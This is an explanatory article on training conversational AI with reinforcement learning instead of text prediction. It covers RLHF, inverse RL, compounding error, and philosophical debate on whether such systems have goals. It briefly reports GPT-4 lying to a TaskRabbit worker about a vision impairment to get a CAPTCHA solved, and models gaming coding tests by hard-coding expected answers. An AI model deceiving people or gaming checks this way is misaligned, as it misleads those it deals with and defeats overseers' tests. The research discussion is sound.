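# Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Goal-Directed Conversation

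## What does it mean to train a conversational system on goals instead of text?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which assign probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far. A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a reward, a number that scores how well a reply or a whole conversation served some goal. Training changes the system's behaviour to increase its total reward over a whole course of action.

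The difference between training on goals and training on text matters most when a conversation has a purpose. In *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* (The Gradient, 2024), Kenneth Li uses the term "purposeful dialogue" for a conversation of several rounds that centres on a goal. Li's main example is travel planning. Nobody can list every preference of every companion in one message, so a useful planner has to ask questions. Several researchers hold that text prediction alone cannot supply this purpose, and that RL or a related method can.

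### Predicting text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives a probability to a whole sequence $w_1, \dots, w_n$ by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens one after another, each conditional on those before it:

$$P_\theta(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P_\theta(w_1)\; P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training tunes them to lower a quantity called the loss. The version below follows Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose online edition Lambert was still revising in November 2026:

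$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log P_\theta(w_1, \dots, w_n)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of human text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, so the loss is the average negative log-probability of what people wrote. Each token adds a separate term because the logarithm of a product is a sum. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, 4.61 if one in a hundred, and nothing if the model was certain of it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if 70% of people continue a sentence in one way, the best prediction for that continuation is 70%. What happened after someone wrote the sentence affects the loss only as more text to predict.

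Pretraining is this procedure on an enormous scale. According to Li, the text is mostly news, books and computer code, with a small share of forum posts that resemble dialogue. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer it. Lambert shows an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an act against internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday.

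To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers train it further on chosen examples of good conversation. Most of the literature calls this imitation step supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Lambert states that the loss function stays the same as in pretraining. The data change to roughly a million prompts with good answers, and developers usually leave the user's words out of the loss so that the model learns to predict only the assistant's side. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore class both pretraining and fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, an older term for learning to act by copying a demonstrator's choices. One of their examples is ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system that learned to mimic human drivers.

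### Conversation as a series of decisions

RL needs a description of conversation in terms of choices and their results. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which models acting step by step in a changing situation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines one for agents that talk to customers.

The state $s_t$ is the transcript so far, ending with the other person's latest message. The action $a_t$ is the agent's next reply. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible reply in each state, and in current systems it is a language model. The other person then responds, and the longer transcript becomes the next state. The reward $r_t$ is a number that can depend on the state, the reply and what the person does next. Jiang and colleagues concentrate on outcome rewards, which stay at zero until a result occurs, such as a purchase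 or a resolved complaint.

Other researchers define actions differently. Sun and van der Schaar treat each token as an action, so the next state is simply the existing text plus that token. When an action is a whole reply, the next state can't be known in advance because it depends on what the other speaker says. *SocialRL* (2026), a method for training agents on social scenarios, rewards each completed utterance and hides the partner's private goal from the agent, which is realistic. In his December 2022 essay *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, Sergey Levine points out that much of the state of any conversation exists only in the two speakers' minds, so a transcript records only part of it.

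The return is the total reward from some point onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some work on language models, such as *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drops discounting by setting $\gamma = 1$. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average return from that state onward for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the average return if the agent gives reply $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better a reply is than the policy's average from that state.

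RL then looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_1] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over the conversations that arise when the agent follows $\pi$. It helps to hold this against the prediction loss. The prediction loss is an average over text that people have already written. The RL objective is an average over conversations in which the policy itself takes part, so a change in the policy changes the conversations. And where the loss has the log-probability of a person's words, the objective has a reward, which can be high for a reply that hardly anyone in the data gave.

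### A worked example

Suppose a company has records of thousands of sales chats in which the buyer first offers $400. The seller accepts in 70% of them and makes a counter-offer in the other 30%. Nine in ten counter-offers lead to a sale at $480, and the rest lose the sale.

Accepting earns $400, and a counter-offer earns 0.9 × $480 = $432 on average. A perfect imitator accepts and counters as often as the sellers did, so it averages 0.7 × $400 + 0.3 × $432 = $409.60. A policy that always counters averages $432, using only sentences that are already in the records.

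| Policy | Average earnings per chat | Prediction loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | $400.00 | infinite |
| Perfect imitator (counters 30% of the time) | $409.60 | 0.61 |
| Counters 99% of the time | $431.68 | 3.23 |
| Always counters | $432.00 | infinite |

The loss column treats each reply as a single choice, and the loss is infinite wherever a policy gives zero probability to something sellers did. The policy that counters 99% of the time has more than five times the imitator's loss, yet it makes $22 more per chat. A chatbot that always produced the most common reply, shown in the top row, would accept every offer and earn less than the imitator.

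In these terms, the value of the opening state under the imitator's policy is $409.60. Countering has an action-value of $432, so its advantage is $22.40, while accepting has an advantage of minus $9.60. These values are averages, and one counter-offer in ten earns nothing, so a single record of a lost sale looks like evidence against countering. When each chat has only one decision, a few hundred records are enough to show that countering is better on average. When the system sends twenty replies before the result is known, it is much harder to work out which replies deserve the credit, a problem called credit assignment.

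The $432 policy is best only for the stated reward. If haggling delays the payment by a turn and the designer has set $\gamma$ at 0.9, a counter-offer is worth 0.9 × 432 = $388.80, and the best policy accepts. It also accepts if the reward is one point per closed sale, whatever the price. Someone has to choose the reward, and conversations rarely come with one. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process with the reward missing.

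### Inverse reinforcement learning, causal learning and RLHF

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to fill that gap by looking for a reward that would lead someone maximising it to act as the sellers did, whereas imitation copies the sellers directly. Sun and van der Schaar warn that more than one reward can fit the same behaviour, as the example shows. Sellers who accept $400 may dislike haggling so much that avoiding it is worth more than $32 to them, or they may dread a lost sale so much that they count it as a loss of more than $320 on top of the missing revenue. Accepting is the best choice under either reward, so the records of the opening exchange are not enough to distinguish the two.

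Causal learning means learning what an action would cause, rather than what usually occurs alongside it. The $432 figure depends on the assumption that buyers who got a counter-offer were like those who did not, but sellers may have countered only when a buyer sounded keen. A counter-offer beats $400 only if buyers accept it more than five times in six. If the other buyers would have accepted less often than that, countering them would earn less than $400 on average, even if the recorded success rate is higher.

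Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's choices between replies. Lambert describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tuned a language model on about 10,000 examples so that it followed instructions. People then compared replies to about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to give the preferred reply the higher score. Under the usual assumption, the probability that people prefer reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Finally, the developers used RL to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a form of IRL because it infers an objective from human judgements.

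RLHF in this standard form differs from the seller's problem because, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up the entire episode. A person rating the seller's replies would read "I accept" and "Could you do $480?" and pick the one that seemed better, so the rating would not depend on whether the buyer eventually paid. Levine calls this the difference between preferences and intentions. Levine's 2022 example was ChatGPT, which gave uncannily compelling answers but almost never asked a clarifying question.

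### Three claims to keep apart

Writers on this subject tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- Text predictors lack goals. This concerns what prediction puts into a system, and it turns partly on what one means by a goal.
- Training on reward makes better conversational agents. Experiments can test this: hold the conversations and count the sales, or the resolved complaints.
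- Such training gives a system desires. Sales figures cannot settle this without a theory of what desires are.

Each claim could be true or false without the others. A predictor might pick up something like goals from the people it imitates, and reward training could still make it a better negotiator. Or a predictor might have no goals and still sell as well as any reward-trained system, because its developers trained it to imitate only the best sellers. A one-line script that answers every $400 offer with "$480" also earns $432 a chat, and few people would say that it wants the money. Lambert introduces RL with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and learns by trial and error when to switch on the heater. The mathematics is the same as for a chatbot. Anyone who thinks reward training gives the chatbot desires has to explain why the thermostat is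 different or accept that it has desires too.

Levine wrote that an RL algorithm "would provide intentionality and goal-directed behavior". Goal-directed behaviour would be visible in the results, but whether the system also has intentionality is a separate question.

### What the assistants of 2026 have already had

The contrast between text predictors and reward-trained agents was sharper a few years ago. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up next-token prediction, when OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then began applying large amounts of RL to pretrained models. Lambert reports that DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made this style of training famous, used about 147,000 hours of processor time for RL, roughly 5%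 of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, Lambert adds, a single experimental run in research on scaling RL could use 10,000 to 100,000 hours.

The companies' own documents are consistent with this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes its better behaviour to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during RL. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, and says paid workers help improve the company's models by selecting the replies they prefer. The term "text predictor" is therefore strictly accurate only for the base model, which the public seldom uses.

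That doesn't make the old argument obsolete, because RL varies in what it rewards and over how many turns. Much of its recent growth has come from tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. RLHF mostly scores one reply at a time, and Jiang and colleagues note that the most widely used tools for it have single-turn objectives. Coding agents do train over many steps, but they interact with a computer, which is always available and responds in training as it would in real use. A conversational agent needs a person or a user simulator (a model that plays the person's part), and Jiang and colleagues say that a faithful simulator is difficult to build. An assistant may therefore have had a great deal of RL, with very little of it concerned with where a conversation with a person would stand five turns later. It is still an open question which rewards, over how many turns,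 produce which skills.

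## Do text predictors lack goals, and would reward training supply them?

The argument for training conversational systems on reward usually has four steps:

- Text prediction scores a model only on how well it matches what people wrote.
- Matching text is not a goal, because it does not aim at any change in the world.
- A model acquires only the aims that its training encourages, so a text predictor has none.
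- RL encourages whatever earns reward, so a model that learns from the results of conversations will come to pursue those results.

The claim about scoring follows directly from the prediction loss, and nobody disputes it. The rest is contested.

### Why prediction might not amount to a goal

Levine argues that a conventional language model's training objective favours the right answer to a mathematics problem only because people typed wrong answers less often. Training pushes the model to look human as much as to be correct. Levine compares the model to an architect who is too busy getting the columns in the right Greco-Roman style to check that the building will stand.

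He still thinks the model is valuable, because it models people, or most literally the buttons they press on keyboards. An RL algorithm could plan by trying out candidate remarks on the model to see how a person would probably answer. Or it could start from the model's internal representations and learn to estimate how well each remark will turn out. Either way, the RL algorithm would add intention to the language model's understanding of people.

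This is why Levine does not think that RLHF, which rewards what raters prefer, is enough. People may find it hard to say in advance which replies will lead to a given end. Recommendation engines avoid this problem because they learn from clicks, so nobody has to say which recommendation is better. Levine's more ambitious example is a tutor whose reward is the student's score on an exam after the lesson. Suppose the student makes an algebra mistake. A rater might well prefer a clear correction to a question that leaves the student to find the mistake, even if students who get the question do better on the exam. In that case, a reward based on exam scores would favor the question.

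Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, goes further. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." In his view, a model's predictions have no influence on the tokens it receives. Like the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Sutton sees language models as imitators. He thinks they don't understand the world but copy people who do. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so a system without goals may behave but isn't intelligent.

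Sutton also concludes that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so experience cannot show whether a remark was right. He denies that a language model predicts the effects of its own remarks in any substantive sense, because a surprising reply does not lead it to change. Patel objected that you can ask a model what the user is likely to say next, and that models abandon a failing approach halfway through a mathematics problem. Patel is right about what happens within one conversation, but Sutton means lasting changes to the model, which normally stop when training ends.

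Sutton's alternative is a continuous stream of sensation, action and reward, in which a system learns what follows from its actions and changes them to collect more reward. He and David Silver argued for this at length in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", where they contrast rewards based on human prejudgement, in which a rater scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, with rewards based on what happens afterwards. This is close to Levine's distinction between preferences and ends. Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, where he accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. The proofs of long-open conjectures that RL-trained language models produced in 2026 therefore do not refute his view of goals, but they do count against his view that a text predictor is the wrong place to start.

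The linguist Michael Franke, in *Wittgenstein says*, a blog post about ChatGPT, approaches the question through inverse reinforcement learning. Franke asks what people would do if the reward behind human language were predictability. They would say nothing, or repeat a single word forever. If everyone always said the same word, a model could give it a probability of one, and the prediction loss would be zero. Franke concludes that the prediction objective provides no incentive to use language to achieve anything. Franke thinks RL fine-tuning changes this "only a bit". Silence would no longer be the best policy, but being a helpful assistant is only one of the many things people do with language.

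Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who defend language models, accept much of this in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentaries on an earlier article about what linguists can learn from these systems. One commentary argued that the need to communicate stops a language from collapsing into something highly predictable but useless, which is Franke's thought experiment in evolutionary form. Futrell and Mahowald find this compelling, and they allow that simple next-word predictors might have no goals or intentions of their own. But they attribute this to a training regime that developers have largely abandoned. They call training with communicative objectives "the path forward", and they include RLHF, interaction among several agents, and language tasks tied to the world. They offer no experiment to support this expectation, and Levine would not accept RLHF as training with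 a communicative objective.

### Goals that a predictor can borrow

People write for reasons, and working out those reasons makes an author's next sentence easier to predict. So a predictor may have goals even if prediction is not itself a goal.

On this basis, Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that these representations then affect what the model writes in the way a speaker's intentions affect speech. Andreas takes these terms from a standard model of agency, in which an agent has beliefs about the state of the world and desires that rank possible futures, and forms intentions about how to reach the ones it prefers.

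In the simplest demonstration, Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions, and trained a small language model on it. A third of the encyclopedia's invented authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who is not named. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token alone. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over articles by the first type of author, the model produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

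These imaginary authors have beliefs but no goals, so the experiment supports the claim about desires only by analogy. Andreas also cites real cases. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one artificial neuron that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's star rating was high or low, although the model had never seen the ratings. Forcing the neuron to an extreme value changed the attitude expressed in the reviews the model wrote.

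The evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith and described a desire to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The professor prompt may have led the models to simulate a writer with a goal, but the percentages would look the same if it had only signalled a kind of text in which true statements are common.

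Andreas does not think the encyclopedia model as a whole is an agent with something to communicate, since its articles can contradict one another. The borrowed goal belongs to the simulated author. A predictor trained on the sales records from the earlier example could learn to tell from a seller's first lines whether that seller haggles, and then continue by haggling if so. A designer who wanted a haggler could put a haggler's first lines in the prompt. The chatbot would then hold out for $480 as long as those lines stayed in its context, about as skilfully as the hagglers in the records.

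Whether this amounts to an intention depends on how strictly one defines intention. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use a strict standard based on human communicative intentions, which are fairly stable, cohere with the person's other beliefs and aims, and form part of larger intentions. For example, a lecturer intends to explain one objection to utilitarianism as part of a larger intention to teach the students. A language model that answers as a bird scientist tends to get its facts right, but the same model answering as a conspiracy theorist might write that birds do not exist. Millière and Buckner also doubted that language models could plan and pursue goals over long periods. Agents that work on a software task for hours have since weakened that objection, but their objection about consistency still applies.

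Even so, Millière and Buckner allow that a model can act on sub-goals that emerge from a goal in its prompt. Their example is a safety test of GPT-4 that OpenAI reported in 2023. The model asked a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. People had set the goal of getting past the CAPTCHA, but the model came up with the lie as a step towards it. Millière and Buckner call the case an anecdote. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so it was not a pure text predictor.

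### Is prediction already a kind of reinforcement learning?

Patel also replied to Sutton that early in training, a language model predicts a token that differs from the one in the text, much as a child tries to say a word and gets it wrong. He called this "very short-horizon RL".

The comparison is nearly right for a single token. Suppose that the model guesses by drawing a token at random according to its own probabilities, and earns a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text. If it gives the correct token a probability of $p$, its expected reward is also $p$. To improve, training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The gradient of the expected reward is

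$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\, \nabla_\theta \log p$$

while text prediction follows $\nabla_\theta \log p$. Both point the same way, and they differ only in the factor $p$. A model that gave the correct token one chance in a hundred would take a step a hundredth as large under RL, so RL would learn more slowly from its worst mistakes.

Over many examples, though, the two methods produce different behavior. Text prediction on the sales records produces a model that outputs "accept" 70% of the time, as the sellers did. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and $q$ is the probability of guessing "accept", the expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. A system rewarded for correct guesses would therefore learn to output "accept" every time.

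Another difference remains whatever reward is chosen, because the model's guesses don't change the training text. Sutton made the related point that language models learn from something "that will never be available during its normal life", since nobody supplies the correct next action while one is living. Patel mentioned school, and then the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody can work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the argument about seals but regarded imitation as a small addition to trial and error. The disagreement is partly about order, since a child already wants food before copying a hunter, whereas a language model starts by imitating.

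In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) uses the same difference as a test of agency. The philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria would count both kinds of system as agents, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Butlin thinks only RL produces agents, because it is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output leads to. An RL system can therefore learn to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs and do well over a whole episode. Butlin describes supervised learning, which includes text prediction, as merely improving the responses to individual inputs.

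For chatbots, the result of this test depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, RLHF passes, because early tokens become part of the input for later ones and the reward comes when the reply is complete. If the whole reply is an action, standard RLHF fails, because the episode ends before the user can answer. An assistant could then be an agent when composing a paragraph but not when holding a conversation. Training on the results of several exchanges would remove the ambiguity.

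### What would count as a desire?

Someone could agree that a reward-trained chatbot is an agent and still doubt that it wants anything. According to the dispositional view, which Robert Stalnaker gave a well-known formulation in 1984, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A chatbot that steers buyers towards $480, and changes tactics when one approach fails, fits this definition quite well, whereas a script that answers "$480" to everything fits it badly, because it would carry on even if the answer drove every buyer away. On this view, how the disposition arose makes no difference, so imitation or a prompt would create a desire as well as RL would if it produced the same behaviour across the same range of situations.

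Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), objects that people want many things they are not disposed to do anything about. A job applicant, for example, can want a committee to decide in her favour without any intervention from her. In Schroeder's own theory, which centres on learning, to desire something is for one's representation of it to contribute to a reward signal in the RL sense. He identifies this signal in humans with activity in the brain's dopamine system. On this view, desires usually lead to action and pleasure but do not consist in either. Julia Haas's *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, also argues that principles from RL can inform debates about how to characterise desire.

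Schroeder's theory fits reward-trained chatbots poorly. In RLHF the reward signal comes from the reward model, a separate network that users never encounter, and the signal stops when training ends. If the theory applies to such systems at all, it applies to the chatbot and the reward model together during training, and the finished chatbot no longer has whatever desires the pair had. A system that kept learning from reward while in use, as Sutton recommends, would fit the theory much better.

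In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that a reward-trained system, if it wanted anything, would want reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. An agent that had earned reward for eating pizza would have to choose the reward over the pizza. A comparable test for a sales chatbot rewarded for recorded sales would be a buyer who offers to enter a $480 sale in the company's records and pay nothing. Many people expect very capable policies to be reward optimizers, but Turner strongly disagrees.

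Turner's argument concerns policy gradients, a family of RL methods that includes PPO, which is commonly used for RLHF. In these methods, the reward controls how strongly each update reinforces the preceding behaviour. The policy does not have to represent the reward, or even receive it as an input. Training strengthens whatever tendencies preceded high rewards, so a chatbot trained on revenue might end up pursuing a high price, a cheerful buyer or a quick "yes" if all three had usually gone together.

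According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a reader's question about Turner's essay, the blogger Gwern has objected that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Some algorithms predict the reward of each candidate action and choose the action with the highest prediction. Such a system aims at its own estimate of the reward every time it acts. Levine's planner, which tries out remarks on a language model, could easily be one. Turner's conclusion is therefore safest for the methods that the essay names.

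Language models often earn reward in ways their designers did not intend, for example by writing the expected answers to a program's tests straight into the code. In a later post, TurnTrout replies that a model doing this has found an unintended solution, which is different from searching for an input that would maximize the reward model's score.

Schroeder's theory agrees with Turner that a person who wants pizza wants the pizza, not the dopamine. They would disagree about a chatbot that has finished training. On Turner's account it can keep the aims it acquired in training, but on Schroeder's it has no aims once the reward signal stops. If Turner is right, the reward alone is not enough to predict what a system will pursue, and the system itself has to be tested.

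### Measuring goal-directedness

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it does not apply the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

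$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how well the model did, $R_{\text{random}}$ is how well it would have done by acting at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is how well it would have done by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

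In the simplest of their tasks, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so it helped to measure several times. To find out what each model was capable of, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill would get it to 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

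Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Some tasks required the models to plan two towers of equal height, or to build them despite random errors and distracting passages from Wikipedia. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with scores so near the maximum that the researchers could not be certain they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but it then measured each block only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but the model still did much less than its abilities allowed.

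The models kept roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait. But it covers only goals that appear in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, so skipping measurements could serve that goal instead. All eight models were assistants with training beyond text prediction, so the scores cannot show whether RL made them more goal-directed.

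People also set goals that nobody gave them. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions, running each model 50 times. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions as the goal and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. A surprise test on all six potions followed. The table gives average results. Entropy measures how widely players spread their choices, from 0 for always choosing the same potion to 1.79 for choosing all six equally often.

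| Player | Entropy of goals | Chose the same goal again | Correct during play | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly, which explains why it did so well during play and so badly in the test. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as exploiting a known solution for positive feedback. This looks more like pursuing a narrow goal than having no goal. When the researchers had GPT-5 reason step by step, its entropy fell further, to 0.04. Claude's behavior is harder to interpret, since it kept choosing the first potion on the list and rarely got it right.

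Centaur's developers had fine-tuned it on psychology experiments to predict human choices. Its goals were nearly as varied as people's, but it learned far less from them than people did from theirs. In imitating people, Centaur had copied the variety of their goals without much of the learning that goes with it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, because behaviour alone leaves room for doubt about what a system is pursuing. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were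 towards the key. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

The model therefore represents the goal it has been asked to reach, which is evidence for Andreas's view that such representations can guide what a model does, but does not show that the model wants to reach it. Turner would expect reward training to leave behind tendencies like the model's attraction to the useless key, but text prediction could equally explain it, since keys in stories and games are usually worth picking up. Testing one model on the same mazes before and after its RL would help separate these explanations.

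## When should learning from reward beat copying human conversation?

Whether or not learning from reward gives a chatbot goals, a developer still has to decide whether it will produce better conversations than imitation would. The oldest theoretical argument for reward is that an imitator's mistakes can multiply as a conversation goes on.

### Small mistakes in long conversations

An imitator learns from the situations that its human demonstrators got into. After a mistake it may face a situation that no demonstrator ever faced, where it has nothing to copy, so another mistake becomes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator in a situation typical of the demonstrator. If each step costs between 0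 and 1, the total expected cost $C$ satisfies

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the imitator's. Each of the $T$ steps brings a chance $\epsilon$ of a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With 20 replies and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost could reach 20² × 0.01 = 4 spoiled replies, against 0.2 if each mistake spoiled only itself.

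*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which the number of mistakes does grow this way. Each output depends on the one before, so one error makes the following outputs wrong until another error cancels it. At an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives an average of 1.9 mistakes over 20 steps and 6.4 over 40.

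Whether learning from reward beats copying depends largely on whether a conversation can recover from a mistake. Suppose one wrong step adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the imitator's extra cost over $T$ steps is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate in the situations it gets into itself. If a support agent gets a customer's name wrong, $u$ is small because the agent can apologise and carry on. If the agent tells the customer to wipe the wrong disk, $u$ is large because the mistake can't be undone.

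Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger to keep that error rate low. The imitator acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the imitator trains again on all the data collected so far. For a chatbot, this would mean holding conversations with people and then having an expert write the reply it should have given at every turn. That is expensive, but it involves no reward. Compounding error is therefore a reason to train a chatbot on conversations it has taken part in, but RL is only one way to do that.

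### When imitation avoids the problem

Language models learn by minimising log loss, the prediction loss described earlier, whereas the older analysis counted wrong steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the difference matters. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

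Here $J$ is expected total reward, $R$ is the most reward a conversation can earn, $n$ is the number of recorded conversations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The length $T$ does not appear.

This is because the log losses of the separate steps add up to the log loss of the whole conversation. Training on $n$ conversations therefore limits the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a conversation, not just at a given turn. If a conversation is worth at most one sale, a departure can lose at most one sale, however many turns remain. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but they took the error per step as given, while Foster and colleagues worked out how much error would remain after training on $n$ conversations.

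The result holds only if the model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, or $|\Pi|$ will grow with length. The total reward must not grow with length either. If every turn can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. People also vary their replies, so the error bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. Length still makes no difference if there is one reward per conversation, but with a reward at every turn, the number of recordings needed can grow with $T^2$ again.

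Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and longer episodes hardly hurt performance. They also trained small language models to close a string of brackets in the right order, and these imitators got worse as the strings got longer. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrator's policy, which takes a more complex network to represent when the strings are long. A support call in which the twentieth reply depends on a detail from the third may be more like the bracket task than the walking task.

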